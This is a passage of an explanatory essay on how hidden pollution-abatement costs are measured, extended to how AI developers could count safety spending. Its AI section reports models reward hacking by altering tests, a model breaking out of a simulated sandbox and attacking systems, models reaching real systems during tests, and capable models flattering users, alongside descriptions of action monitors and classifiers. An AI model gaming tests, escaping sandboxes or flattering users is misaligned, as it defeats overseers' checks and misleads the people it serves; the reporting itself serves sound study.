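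Their first argument has a gap, because random reporting errors could have produced some of the 62 cents. In their model, total cost is the sum of production cost and reported abatement cost. If they calculated production cost by subtracting reported abatement cost from total cost, a plant that overreported abatement by $100,000 would appear to have production costs that were $100,000 too low. Random errors would then create a negative correlation between the two, and reporting that was accurate on average would look like overstatement.

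The 2003 model gives another reason to distrust results from tracking the same plants over time. When Shadbegian and Gray added fixed effects to a simple version with only capital, labour and materials, they estimated that extra capital slightly reduced output at refineries and steel mills. The estimate was not statistically significant, but its sign suggests that year-to-year changes at these plants were a poor guide even to how ordinary equipment affected output. Shadbegian and Gray had no clear explanation for the fixed-effects results and relied mainly on comparisons between plants.

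The coefficient can also include costs unrelated to the plant's pollution. For motor vehicle makers, Morgenstern and colleagues estimated $20.66 of cost per reported dollar, even with fixed effects. They suspected that pollution rules for factories and for cars had tightened at the same time. The cost of building cleaner cars would then have looked like a hidden cost of reducing factory pollution.

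Morgenstern and colleagues describe an ideal experiment that could avoid most of these problems, in which only a randomly chosen group of plants faces stricter regulation. Comparing the increase in total cost with the increase in reported cost would then give b without having to model the differences between plants.

### Unreported spending or lost production

Even if b really is above 1, plants may have filled in the form correctly. A paper mill that is close to its monthly limit on water pollution may have to cut production for a few days. It still pays for its workers and machines, so each ton of paper costs more to make, but the PACE form had no question about this loss. Or the mill may have left out spending that the form did cover. Environmental managers at paper mills told Shadbegian and Gray that respondents tended to omit costs that were hard to quantify, such as the time production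 workers spent on abatement.

Shadbegian and Gray (2003) could not separate these explanations. They estimated that each reported dollar of abatement spending came with a productivity loss of $3.11 at 68 paper mills, $1.80 at 55 refineries and $5.09 at 27 steel mills. (The abstract gives $5.98 for steel, but the results table shows $5.09.) Only the paper mill estimate was significantly above $1. They called the distinction partly a matter of semantics, since lost production would count as unreported spending if the definition of abatement included it.

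They also split each plant's labour, materials and capital into a productive part and an abatement part. If abatement disrupted production, plants with more abatement inputs should have produced less from the same productive inputs, but mostly they did not. At paper mills, a 1 per cent increase in productive labour was associated with 0.21 per cent more output, compared with 0.01 per cent for abatement labour. In the journal version, Shadbegian and Gray (2005) concluded that abatement spending contributed little or nothing to production but had no significant negative effect on the productivity of other inputs. Gallaher and colleagues took this as evidence that plants had under-reported their spending.

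If a plant fails to report some of its abatement labour, the model counts those hours as productive labour. The plant then seems to get less output from its productive inputs, just as it would if abatement disrupted production. Underreporting and disruption therefore both predict that reported abatement inputs will have a negative effect on output, so finding almost no effect doesn't clearly favour either explanation.

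### Why industries and regions differ

The productivity lost per reported dollar varied with the type of production as well as the industry. In the 2003 model, paper mills that made their own pulp, a dirtier process than making paper from bought pulp, lost $3.94 per reported dollar, while other mills lost $0.95. *Plant vintage, technology, and environmental regulation* (Gray and Shadbegian, 2003) again concluded that paper mills' reports substantially understated their costs. In the working paper of the same title, which covers 116 mills, almost all of the productivity loss came from mills with a pulping process. A single coefficient for the paper industry therefore averages two very different groups.

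Dirtier plants must have left out more costs, or lost more production, for each dollar they reported. They may also have spent more because each further cut in pollution costs more than the last, but the form should have captured that extra spending, so it would not by itself explain their higher costs per reported dollar.

Becker and Henderson's *Costs of Air Quality Regulation* (1999) relied less on the plants' reports. It compared total production costs in areas that failed to meet federal air quality standards, where regulation was stricter, with costs in areas that met them. Costs were higher in the strictly regulated areas, particularly for younger plants, and estimates of the cost of regulation based on PACE data were generally lower than those based on total costs. This supports the view that the survey missed some of the burden, but areas with dirty air may also be expensive places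 to run a factory for other reasons. Gray and Shadbegian's 2003 article found similar effects at older and newer paper mills, so the age pattern did not appear everywhere.

The main evidence that the reported figures overstated the cost comes from oil refineries around Los Angeles. According to Gallaher and colleagues, a 2001 study by Berman and Bui found that investment in abatement capital there had raised productivity. If so, the refineries' reported abatement spending was higher than the net cost of abatement. A refinery that must replace a unit to cut emissions may get one that also wastes less fuel or crude oil. Those savings lower the refinery's total costs but not the abatement spending it reports.

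Most economists doubt that regulation often pays for itself in this way, because firms already have reason to adopt a process that would save them money. Regulation can save firms money only if they have been overlooking profitable changes. The Los Angeles results don't show that this is common, and national estimates that followed individual refineries over time were $0.97, $1.59 and $3.45 per reported dollar. Morgenstern and colleagues' average for the four industries also shows that extra abatement was not free overall.

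### How much the tests reveal about integrated changes

Integrated process changes often save money, which is one reason to expect b to fall below 1. If a plant reports spending $1 million a year on a closed-loop system that recovers $600,000 of chemicals, its total cost rises by only $400,000 and b is 0.4. The plant has reported correctly, because the survey instructions were to list savings separately as cost offsets.

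But an overstated report can produce an equally low coefficient. Suppose the plant writes off the earlier $10.0 million production line, including its $1.2 million of low-emission features, over ten years. If it counts the whole line as abatement, it reports $1.0 million of abatement depreciation a year instead of $120,000. This gives a b of 0.12 even though the line saves nothing. The coefficient alone can't show whether abatement was profitable or the plant failed to separate it from production.

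Integrated capital also had little influence on the productivity estimates. Gray and Shadbegian measured abatement by annual operating costs, so the price of a cleaner production line counted only through depreciation. In their 2003 data, depreciation was 24 per cent of abatement operating costs at paper mills, 15 per cent at refineries and 22 per cent at steel mills. Process changes made up about 35 per cent of abatement capital in paper and oil but only 5 per cent in steel. If depreciation was divided in the same way, integrated capital accounted for roughly 9 per cent of R at paper mills, 5 per cent at refineries and 1 per cent at steel mills. Plants could therefore have made large mistakes in splitting the cost of these lines without changing b much.

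Comparisons between plants show the largest hidden costs in steel, the industry with the smallest reported share of process changes. Errors in splitting the integrated capital that steel mills reported therefore can't explain those estimates. The hidden costs must have come from other sources, such as unrecorded labour and energy, lost production, or process changes that the mills never reported.

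Shadbegian and Gray (2003) made the only direct comparison by type of abatement. They classed a plant as process-intensive if process changes made up a larger share of its abatement investment than at the median plant in its industry.

| Industry | Cost per reported $1, plants relying more on end-of-pipe control | Cost per reported $1, plants relying more on process changes |
|---|---|---|
| Paper | $2.50 | $4.02 |
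| Oil | $1.20 | $2.40 |
| Steel | $2.87 | $5.91 |

They had expected plants with more process changes to lose less productivity per dollar, but found that these plants lost more. They suggested that these plants might understate their operating costs more than other plants did, which fits what RTI learned about plants' accounts on its site visits.

However, the differences are too uncertain to establish this. Shadbegian and Gray describe the difference for paper as significant, but its t-statistic in their table is 1.53, below the usual threshold of about 1.96, and the results for oil and steel are even weaker. In their 2005 version, they reported little evidence of significant differences between types of abatement investment.

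Plants with more process changes were also 4.4 per cent more productive overall in paper and 5.4 per cent more productive in steel, with almost no difference in oil. The cleaner processes may have been more efficient, or well-run companies may have adopted them sooner. Paper mills' reported abatement capital is another sign of shared costs. It was the only abatement input that added about as much to output as its productive equivalent, as one would expect if some of that equipment also made paper.

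None of these tests can recover spending that plants left out entirely, for example under the primary-purpose rule, because zero multiplied by any coefficient is zero. The estimates also come from studies published before plants' 2005 returns were available, so they describe reporting on the older forms and can't be used to correct the $3.6 billion of prevention operating costs in the 2005 figures.

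## What other ways are there to measure spending built into production?

Statistical offices and economists have tried three alternatives to the PACE rules. European and Canadian offices also ask firms how much they spent, but use different rules to separate environmental spending from production spending. In some other surveys, plants report what they did about pollution instead of what they paid. Economists can also estimate the cost without the plants' own cost figures, by comparing how much plants with different emissions produce from the same inputs. Only the second method works without a baseline, but it doesn't produce a cost figure.

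### Europe's baseline is the cheapest similar machine on sale

Eurostat, the European Union's statistical office, collects separate figures for end-of-pipe and integrated investment. Its *Definitions and guidelines for measurement and reporting of company environmental protection expenditure* (2001) gives the rule for telling them apart. Its *Environmental protection expenditure accounts* (2017), a handbook for national statisticians, keeps the rule almost unchanged.

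The rule begins with a physical test. Equipment counts as end-of-pipe if it stands at the end of the production line or outside it. A filter inside the line also counts if the line would work much the same without it. For example, a paint shop could remove a solvent filter and carry on painting, so it reports the filter's whole price. It couldn't remove the low-nitrogen-oxide burner that heats its drying oven, so the burner is integrated technology and the shop has to split its cost.

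The firm reports only how much more it paid than the price of the cheapest available alternative with similar functions and characteristics, apart from environmental ones. Eurostat's examples are the extra cost of double-walled storage tanks, low-noise machinery and pylons that fit the landscape. For the $10.0 million production line, this method gives the same $1.2 million as the PACE incremental-cost rule.

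This baseline is easier to find than the PACE one, because the manager can look at what equipment makers sell and doesn't have to imagine the plant without environmental concerns. It is harder to decide what counts as having "similar functions". If the plain line on sale at $8.8 million is also slower, it isn't a fair comparison. A plain line of the same speed might cost $9.3 million, which would reduce the environmental part to $0.7 million, but nobody makes that line, so somebody has to estimate its price.

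Eurostat also has a purpose test, which depends on the equipment's main function. A firm reports its environmental equipment whether the purchase was meant to obey the law, satisfy customers, gain market share or improve the firm's image. However, it must leave out anything it would have done regardless of environmental concerns. The manufacturer with the more accurate spray guns would still have to say whether it would have bought them for the savings alone.

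As with equipment, the firm compares the cost of running the cleaner process with what it would have cost to run the alternative. But it must also report costs before subtracting any savings. If the cleaner process needs €100,000 more labour a year and €150,000 less energy, a simple comparison of running costs gives minus €50,000, so the firm would have to work out the €100,000 separately.

### What happens when the cleaner machine becomes standard

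Eurostat tells firms to report nothing if the cleaner machine is the standard one and no cheaper, dirtier alternative is available. Managers filling in the PACE form had to infer this from the definition of incremental cost. Eurostat's explicit instruction should make firms' answers more consistent, but it also means that reported spending can fall as cleaner equipment becomes standard, even though more firms are using it.

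Suppose 100 plants a year buy the $10.0 million line, while another 100 keep their old lines and add a $1.2 million scrubber. As long as the plain line is on sale, each group reports $120 million, and integrated technology makes up half of the total. Once makers stop selling the plain line, the first group reports nothing, and the integrated share drops from 50 per cent to zero even though the plants are buying the same equipment as before. Two countries could also report different amounts for identical machines if the dirtier version was on sale in only one of them.

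Under the European rules, firms also leave out the loss when environmental law forces them to scrap equipment early. If a plant has to replace a production line that still has a book value of €3 million, it doesn't count that €3 million as environmental expenditure. This matters more for integrated changes than for scrubbers, because a plant can add a scrubber without replacing the line.

Eurostat's accounts of environmental goods and services record the output of cleaner products at full value, without subtracting what ordinary products would have cost. Its expenditure accounts include only the extra cost. If drivers pay €105 million for a cleaner fuel and the ordinary grade would have cost €100 million, the first method gives €105 million and the second gives €5 million (ignoring taxes and retailers' margins). The full value is easier to find because the seller knows it. It is a reasonable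 measure of the size of the market for cleaner fuel, but it overstates the cost of making fuel cleaner by a factor of 21.

For 1999, Eurostat (2002) estimated that industry in the EU invested €5,530 million in pollution treatment and €3,194 million in prevention. Prevention was 37 per cent of the total, close to the 36 per cent that American manufacturers reported for 2005. But the two surveys defined prevention differently. The American figure left out recycling equipment, for instance, while the European guidelines counted some measures to recover waste as prevention. The European figure is also 27 years old, so it doesn't show how much firms have since moved towards integrated technology.

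### Canada asks about spending to comply with rules

Canada's statistical agency at first left out integrated changes. Fritzsche (2007), in *Environment Surveys of Establishments*, describes a pilot survey for 1989 that counted spending only on equipment installed exclusively for pollution control. The agency excluded new production equipment because firms often buy it for several reasons, such as adding capacity or replacing old machines.

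This approach produces figures that are easy to interpret but incomplete. The plant with the scrubber reports the full $1.2 million cost, and the neighbour with the cleaner line reports nothing. If firms replace scrubbers with cleaner lines over time, the survey will show environmental spending falling even if firms spend as much as before.

The agency also learned from the pilot that firms needed a clearer definition of environmental spending. Fritzsche gives the example of two companies that install the same machine, which cuts emissions and raises productivity. One reports it as environmental spending, while the other regards it as a way to reduce production costs and leaves it out.

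From 1994 the agency therefore limited the survey to spending that was mainly meant to protect the environment and was done to comply with laws, conventions or voluntary agreements. Firms could also include spending to meet rules they expected to come into force. A permit or published regulation is better evidence of why headquarters bought a machine than a manager's memory. The resulting total is also closer to the cost of regulation than a PACE total, which mixes required and voluntary spending.

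But a manager can't tell from a permit how much of a machine's price went on meeting its conditions. Suppose the permit for the $10.0 million line requires features costing $0.8 million, and the plant buys better ones for $1.2 million. Only the $0.8 million belongs in the Canadian survey. To calculate it, the manager still needs the price of a hypothetical plain line, $8.8 million, and now also needs the price of a second hypothetical line that only just meets the permit, $9.6 million.

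Fritzsche thought that spending beyond what the rules required could be substantial, and that some firms probably reported it anyway. Many firms didn't track environmental costs in their accounts, and they couldn't always tell what to include from a complex production process. RTI's engineers found the same problems when they visited American plants.

The agency also explored whether tax records could replace some survey questions. It searched a database of company accounts for service firms' waste management expenses, but only about 9,000 of 900,000 firms had listed any. Companies didn't have to show this cost separately, so many had put it under other headings, such as repairs and maintenance. If accounts don't show spending on waste collection, they are unlikely to show how much of a production line's cost was environmental.

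Canada still collects these data and publishes separate estimates for integrated and end-of-pipe spending. Canadian businesses spent C$32.2 billion on environmental activities in 2023, according to Statistics Canada's *Environmental protection expenditures by businesses, 2023* (2026). Only 36.9 per cent of this, or about C$11.9 billion, went on environmental protection, such as managing waste and wastewater or reducing air pollution. The rest went on clean energy, biomaterials and energy efficiency, including C$8.3 billion on nuclear power. Dividing the C$32.2 billion total by industrial output would therefore not give a figure comparable to the PACE results.

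### Asking what a plant did instead of what it paid

The 1999 PACE form had 21 yes/no questions about the plant's methods of treating and preventing pollution, its participation in voluntary environmental programmes, and any tax credits or subsidies it received for environmental work. A manager may know that the plant changed its process to release less solvent, even if they can't say what share of a new production line's cost was environmental. The Census Bureau left the answers to these questions out of its published report.

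Those answers could have helped to explain the low prevention spending in that year's survey. If many plants said they had changed their processes but entered no prevention costs, that would have suggested a problem with the cost question. Some of them might have spent nothing that year, because they had made the change earlier or because it was free. Even so, the number of plants that reported changes but no costs would have set an upper limit on how many had left out their costs.

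Becker and Shadbegian recommended that future surveys ask whether a plant used a technique before asking what it cost. A "no" would then mean the cost was zero, while a "yes" followed by a blank would mean the cost was missing and the Census Bureau should estimate it. The trial form that Gallaher and colleagues tested had a section on abatement activities before the questions about capital and operating costs, so the redevelopment team adopted at least part of this order. Statistics Canada has asked firms in its survey since 1997 which prevention practices and environmental technologies they have adopted, as well as what they spent.

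Answers about activities can track how widely firms have adopted a technique. If the share of plants using closed-loop water systems rises from 30 to 45 per cent while reported prevention spending falls, a reader knows that plants haven't abandoned prevention. The systems may have become cheaper, or plants may have stopped thinking of them as environmental spending.

The main weakness is that a "yes" doesn't show how much a plant spent. One plant might tighten a few leaking valves for $2,000 while another buys the $10.0 million line, and both could tick the same box for equipment changes. An economist can't add up these answers to get a total cost and compare it with the benefits of cleaner air. Once nearly every plant answers "yes", the question also can't record further growth.

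Counting control devices gives more information than a yes/no answer because ten dust filters usually cost more than one. RTI's engineers used such counts to estimate labour. A statistician could also multiply the number of devices by a typical price. This works for scrubbers and filters, but an integrated change may add no device to count, or may even remove one. For example, a furniture maker that switches from solvent-based to water-based coatings can reduce its pollution and scrap the incinerator that burned off the fumes.

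A survey could also ask how many tonnes of pollution a plant avoided. The Canadian pilot for 1989 did this for both pollution control equipment and process changes, but Fritzsche reports that firms used many different units, some gave only broad categories and many couldn't answer. The agency dropped the questions in 1994. An engineer can measure the gas entering and leaving a scrubber, but has to estimate the pollution avoided by a cleaner process. That estimate also needs a baseline, which is how much the old process would have emitted at this year's output.

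A survey could also capture some integrated spending by covering the years before a plant opens. According to Becker and Shadbegian, new plants generally have to install pollution controls before they open, when they aren't yet on the Census Bureau's list and can't receive a form. The survey therefore misses those costs, an omission they considered potentially enormous. They suggested sampling more new plants and asking what each had spent before opening. This seems especially important for integrated technology, since a company is freest to choose a cleaner process when it builds a new plant. The company would still have to work out how much of the building cost was environmental.

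### Measuring the output that a cleaner plant gives up

Economists including Rolf Färe, Shawna Grosskopf and Carl Pasurka have developed a method that doesn't require plants to report abatement costs. It uses a joint-production model, in which a plant uses inputs such as labour, energy and equipment to make both its product and its pollution. The cost of abatement is the amount of product the plant gives up to pollute less.

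Suppose two plants use identical inputs. Plant A makes 100 units of product and 50 units of pollution, while plant B makes 90 units of product and 20 units of pollution. Plant B gave up 10 units of product to avoid 30 units of pollution, or one-third of a unit of product per unit of pollution. The calculation is the same whether plant B used a scrubber or a cleaner production line, and whether or not its managers were thinking about the environment.

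To apply this to many plants, let G(z) be the largest output that plants have shown to be possible with given inputs and z units of pollution. Let G* be the largest output with no limit on pollution. The abatement cost at pollution level z is then

cost = G* − G(z).

For plant B, this is 100 − 90 = 10 units.

Economists need some assumptions to fill the gaps between the plants they observe. They usually assume that a plant can't make any product without some pollution. They also assume that it can always reduce both by the same proportion, so that if 90 units of product with 20 of pollution is possible, so is 45 with 10. This is called weak disposability, and it means that a plant can't get rid of pollution for free. Finally, they assume that mixtures are possible, so that a plant halfway between A and B could make 95 units of product with 35 of pollution. The two plants then give the following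 costs:

| Pollution allowed | Largest possible output | Output given up |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 100 | 0 |
| 35 | 95 | 5 |
| 20 | 90 | 10 |
| 10 | 45 | 55 |

The cost jumps in the last row because neither plant operates with less than 20 units of pollution, so the only known way to go lower is to produce less. A real plant might be able to buy a better filter for much less than the value of 45 units of output. The estimates are therefore more reliable within the range of pollution levels that economists have observed.

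The model can also distinguish abatement from inefficiency. If plant C uses the same inputs to make 85 units of product and 35 of pollution, it makes 15 fewer units of product than plant A. According to the table, lower pollution explains 5 of them. The other 10 are lost to inefficiency, since a well-run plant could have made 95 units with the same pollution.

Profitable changes need no special treatment under this method. If a new process made 102 units of product and only 20 of pollution from the same inputs, the largest possible output would be 102 with or without a pollution limit of 20, so the abatement cost would be zero. Under the PACE rules, a plant that bought this process mainly for environmental reasons would report a cost and list the savings separately.

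### Comparing lost output with PACE spending

An economist could check PACE figures by putting a price on the lost output, but the two amounts can differ even when both are correct. Suppose each plant's inputs cost $15 million a year and the product sells for $200,000 a unit. Plant B uses 10 per cent of its inputs for abatement and reports their full cost, $1.5 million. The 10 units it gives up would have sold for $2.0 million. The extra $0.5 million is the profit plant B would have made on them, which the PACE survey never asked about. A joint-production estimate above the PACE figure therefore doesn't prove that plants left anything off the form.

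The model's estimates can also include differences between plants that have nothing to do with pollution. If plant B has older machines than plant A and would make only 96 units even without abatement, abatement reduces its output by 6 units, not 10. Regressions on reported costs have the same weakness when they compare different plants. A single data error can distort this model's estimates more than a regression's, because the model compares all the other plants with the most productive ones. If plant A's output is wrongly recorded as 104 units, the estimated loss for plant B rises from 10 units to 14.

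Plant A may not show what production without abatement looks like either. It could have its own scrubber, without which it would make 105 units of product and 80 of pollution. Plant B's full abatement cost would then be 15 units, but the estimate would stay at 10 because no plant in the data operates without controls. If every plant moved to plant B's technology, the largest observed output would be 90 units and the estimated cost would fall to zero. Economists can keep plant A's old figures in the comparison, but if plant A would have become more productive since then, its old output would understate what abatement now costs.

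The model also requires data on how much each plant emits, which the PACE survey didn't collect. Economists have to match plants with separate emissions records and decide how to handle plants that release several pollutants.

### Which methods avoid the baseline

Yes/no questions and device counts don't require the price of a dirtier alternative, but without that price they can't measure the cost of an integrated change. Recording the full value of cleaner products also avoids the need for that price, but it counts $8.8 million of ordinary production equipment as environmental.

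The other methods only change where the baseline comes from. Eurostat uses the equipment on sale, and a joint-production model uses other plants. Both baselines are easier to check than a manager's guess about what the company would otherwise have bought, but both give a cost of zero once everyone uses the cleaner technology. The Canadian compliance rule helps decide which projects count, but the manager still has to find the price of the alternative. To keep measuring the cost after the dirtier technology has disappeared, a statistician would have to choose a past year's technology as the baseline and keep estimating what it would cost today. That estimate would become less certain every year.

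## Which AI safety spending is built into building the model?

AI developers can price safety work that runs alongside a model, such as a filter that blocks dangerous answers, but safety that comes from training the model is hard to price because the same training makes the model more useful to customers. Safety research usually has its own staff and computing power, though its results may also improve the product. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, reported in September 2026 that about 6 per cent of the computing power for its AI research went to safety. It did not count work that served safety and capability equally.

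How easily a developer can separate the cost of safety work from other costs depends largely on the stage at which the work takes place. A language model first learns to produce text by predicting the next word across an enormous amount of writing. Developers then train it further to answer questions, follow instructions, write code and refuse certain requests. After that, they run it on servers for customers to use.

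### Safeguards that a developer can switch off

Output classifiers are the nearest equivalent to a scrubber. A classifier is a separate program that checks each request or answer and stops those that break the developer's rules. Anthropic says in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that its released models come with classifiers that block prohibited cyber activity, such as writing malware.

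Eurostat treats a filter as end-of-pipe equipment if the production line would work much the same without it. Classifiers meet this test, since Anthropic gives some outside testers and early partners models with these safeguards reduced, and the models can still write code. The developer can therefore treat the cost of building and running the classifiers, including staff and computing power, as safety spending, without estimating how much of it paid for a better model.

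Misuse monitoring looks for people who use a model to cause harm. Developers apply similar methods to their own AI agents, models that carry out tasks on a computer step by step. Soni's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, a Reuters report, says that about 30,000 agents were working on Anthropic's main internal platform at any one time in August 2026. Anthropic screened each action before the agent carried it out, and blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion decisions that month. A second monitor examines records afterwards and flags one or two in every thousand for further analysis, according to Infobae's *Anthropic propone tres mediciones para comprender el ritmo de desarrollo* (2026).

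A developer can measure the computing power that monitors use. But a company would want some check on 30,000 automated engineers even if it worried only about bugs, so part of this monitoring may be an ordinary cost of using agents.

Dangerous-capability tests measure whether a model could do things like help someone break into a computer network. Like an emissions monitor on a chimney, they measure a hazard without reducing it. The costs include staff time, computing power and a sandbox, which is an isolated computer system meant to keep the model from doing damage. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which models had reached real computer systems during such tests. It paused external cyber tests, moved its own high-risk tests to stronger sandboxes, and built a classifier that blocks escape attempts and alerts a person. Anthropic could identify the cost of each addition.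 Developers can also use the test results in product development, because the results show what the model can do.

### Training that makes a model safer and more useful

To train a model on human preferences, developers have people compare several answers to the same request, then reward the model for producing the kind those people prefer. OpenAI applied this method to GPT-3 in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) to make the model act as its user intended and to prevent unintended behaviour.

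The resulting models, called InstructGPT, had the same architecture as GPT-3 and differed only in this extra training. They followed explicit constraints in instructions more reliably, and human evaluators found their answers more appropriate. The evaluators even preferred answers from an InstructGPT model to those from a GPT-3 model more than 100 times its size. The technique improved OpenAI's product, and OpenAI's researchers also described it as progress on alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people intend.

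OpenAI could add up the cost of the comparisons and the computing power, but the total wouldn't show how much went to safety. Suppose a developer pays for 100,000 comparisons, of which 10,000 concern dangerous requests. It could assign 10 per cent of the cost to safety. But the other 90,000 also teach the model to do what the user asked, which is part of alignment as OpenAI's researchers defined it. On that definition, the entire cost counts as spending on both safety and usefulness.

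Developers also write down principles for how a model should behave, then train the model by using them to judge and correct its answers. Anthropic's "Constitution" is a document of this kind, and its Frontier Safety Roadmap defines alignment as ensuring that models don't cause harm on their own and consistently follow the Constitution. Principles can cover honesty and helpfulness as well as harm, so this training has a joint cost, as training on preferences does.

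A more recent method trains a model to reason about safety rules before it answers. If a user asks about a poisonous chemical, the model might work through the relevant rule and decide to explain first aid but not how to make the chemical. A developer can count the cost of the training examples that teach this. The model also needs a general ability to reason, which the developer has already paid for because customers want help with mathematics and programming.

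The clearest recent example of a joint cost is the repair of training environments. An environment is a practice task that is scored automatically, such as a faulty program with a set of tests that the corrected version must pass. Some models learn to cheat, for instance by changing the tests instead of correcting the program, which developers call reward hacking. In April 2026, Anthropic froze changes to its environments for about a month and flagged more than 10 per cent of those in use for problems ranging from reward hacking to tasks that didn't work.

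Anthropic had a safety reason for the repairs. It deliberately trained a model on 80 environments that allowed cheating, and in later tests the model broke out of a simulated sandbox and attacked other simulated systems. The same model before this training, and several of Anthropic's public models, did nothing comparable. But the repairs also make a model more useful, because a model that fakes its test results is a poor programmer, and a model can't learn the intended skill from a broken task. A developer interested only in sales would have repaired many of the same environments, though nobody knows how many.

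Making training safer can delay it. In February 2026, Anthropic discarded three days of training on one model after seeing signs of reward hacking, and in the summer it paused its riskier environments for several weeks. It also delayed training a powerful new model over security concerns, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues*. The cost of these delays doesn't appear on any invoice. The PACE survey likewise never collected data on lost production.

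### Research that lies between

Interpretability researchers study what happens inside a model between the question and the answer. Anthropic is using their methods to find out whether the models in the July incidents realised they were on the real internet. Oversight researchers look for ways to supervise models whose work people can't easily check. A developer can count the salaries and computing power for both kinds of research, but what the researchers learn about why models fail may also help the developer build a better product.

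| Safety work | Closest PACE counterpart | What a developer can count | What is hard to split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output classifiers | End-of-pipe control | Development, computing power | Very little |
| Misuse monitoring | Emissions monitoring | Computing power, reviewers' time | Checks that also catch ordinary faults |
| Dangerous-capability tests | Emissions monitoring | Staff, sandboxes, outside testers | Results that also guide product development |
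| Interpretability and oversight research | None, because the survey excluded research | Salaries, computing power | Findings that also improve the product |
| Training on preferences, principles or safety rules | Integrated process change | The cost of the whole training run | The share of the run that was for safety |
| Repair of training environments | Integrated process change | Staff time | Repairs the developer would have made anyway |

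### Do safety scores simply rise with capability?

If safety and usefulness come from the same training, more capable models should do better on safety tests even when nobody has tried to make them safer. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) checked this on 26 chat models in *Safetywashing*, their term for presenting an improvement in capability as progress on safety.

They began with the models' scores on 12 tests of general ability, such as mathematics, medical questions and common sense. They put all the tests on the same scale, then used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted combination of tests on which the models differ most. A model's capability score is

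capability score = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + w₁₂z₁₂

where each z is the model's standardised result on a test and each w is the weight of that test. This single number captured 70.8 per cent of the variation between the models. Llama-3 70B scored 4.58, for example, and the smaller and older Llama-2 7B scored −1.86.

Ren and colleagues then ranked the models by capability and by their results on each safety benchmark, and calculated how closely the two rankings agreed. The correlation is 100 per cent if the two rankings are identical and −100 per cent if one is the reverse of the other. For comparison, the general ability tests had an average correlation of 67.5 per cent with one another. The researchers called a correlation under 40 per cent low.

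| Safety benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding long texts (used in oversight research) | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Knowledge of everyday moral norms | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Quality of answers in a conversation | 78.7% |
| GPQA | Graduate-level science (used in oversight research) | 77.7% |
| Chatbot Arena | Which of two answers users prefer | 62.1% |
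| Discrim-Eval | Equal treatment in decisions such as loans | 33.2% |
| CrowS-Pairs | Avoiding stereotypes | 28.5% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harmful conduct in text-based games | −49.9% |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the answer the user wants to hear | −66.8% |

The benchmarks for human preferences, MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena, behaved much like tests of general ability. MT-Bench scores had a correlation of 79.8 per cent with the computing power used to train the model, so a developer could have raised its "alignment" score just by training a bigger model. More capable models did worse on sycophancy, however, because they flattered their users more.

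Small differences between benchmarks changed the correlation. BBQ, a test of social bias, has one set of questions that give the model too little information to answer and another that give it enough. The correlation was −37.3 per cent for the first set and 76.8 per cent for the second. Ren and colleagues criticised Google DeepMind for presenting results on the second set, which mostly tests reading, as evidence of safety.

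These correlations are based on test results, so they are only indirect evidence about costs. Developers with more money may spend more on both capability and safety, which would produce a high correlation even if the two budgets were separate. A low correlation doesn't show that a cost is separable either. Reducing flattery, for example, takes more than making the model more capable, but a developer may do it by changing the preference data in the same training run. The percentages also describe models from 2024 and earlier, and developers have since changed how they train.

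### The case that much safety work can be counted

Ren and colleagues proposed to define safety research as work on goals that researchers can show by measurement to be separable from general capability. They cited techniques that made models more robust without necessarily making them more capable. Under this definition, a developer would leave most preference training out of its safety budget.

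Much of the remaining safety work would have its own staff. On its Alignment Science Blog, Anthropic describes a Safeguards organisation that builds safety mechanisms and maintains the rules for users. A finance department could total that organisation's payroll. Individual research projects can also have clear costs. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes a demonstration, published by Anthropic in April 2026, in which nine Claude agents carried out a safety research project. The agents worked for a combined total of more than 800 hours and used about $18,000 of computing power. That cost is nearly as clear as the price of a scrubber, although it leaves out the cost of developing Claude.

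The total of these items would still be a minimum estimate. Anthropic lists security, safeguards, alignment and policy as the areas where it most needs to prepare, and expects many of its goals to require large efforts across many departments. The safety teams' payroll would not include the work done in other departments.

Another difficulty is that a developer might have paid for some safety work anyway. Semafor's *Anthropic reportedly preparing for IPO* (2025) reports an argument by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that businesses want models that are easy to control and understand, and that such models are also needed to avoid disaster. If he is right, even a developer with no interest in safety would do part of this work to win customers. Amodei has a commercial reason to make this argument, but the InstructGPT result supports it.

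### One-third of budgets and one-fifth of computing power

Several people have proposed that developers spend a fixed share on safety. Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2023), in *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, called for at least one-third of AI research and development budgets to go to safety and ethical use. *Science* published the final version in May 2024.

In 2023, OpenAI pledged to devote 20 per cent of the computing power it had secured by then, over four years, to the alignment of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. That amount was fixed, so if OpenAI's computing power increased tenfold, the pledge would cover only 2 per cent of the new total. OpenAI disbanded the team it had set up for this work in May 2024. To check whether OpenAI kept the pledge, an outsider would need to know how much computing power it had in 2023 and how much the alignment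 work used.

Any target of this kind needs a rule for work that serves both safety and capability. Without one, a developer can move closer to the target by relabelling its preference training as safety. Gan (2026) notes in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* that cloud companies can see whether a customer is training or running a model, but that it is harder to tell safety research from capability research. In his economic model, a developer loses little by committing in advance to a constant safety share, unless safety work also advances capability.

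### What developers disclose now

The most specific recent figure is the 6 per cent that Anthropic published in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. Infobae reports that it covers one week, 13 to 20 July 2026, and includes work such as alignment, interpretability and evaluation. For research done by AI agents, the share was 12 per cent. Anthropic said that independent evaluators would monitor measures of this kind.

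Anthropic counted computing power that advanced safety and capability equally as capability work, and Soni reports that it therefore called the figures conservative. The rule resembles the PACE survey's primary-purpose rule because both classify work by its larger purpose. Its effect on the safety share depends on the amount of joint work, which Soni's report doesn't give. If, for example, 6 per cent of computing power was mainly for safety, 10 per cent served both purposes equally and the rest was mainly for capability, Anthropic's rule would give a safety share of 6 per cent. The share would be 11 per cent if half the joint work counted as safety work and 16 per cent if all of it did.

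The figure also measures computing power instead of money or staff. Safety research usually needs less computing power than training a large model, so safety's share of researchers could be well above 6 per cent. Because the figure covers only research and development, it probably leaves out the cost of the classifiers that check customers' requests, which is among the easiest safety costs to count.

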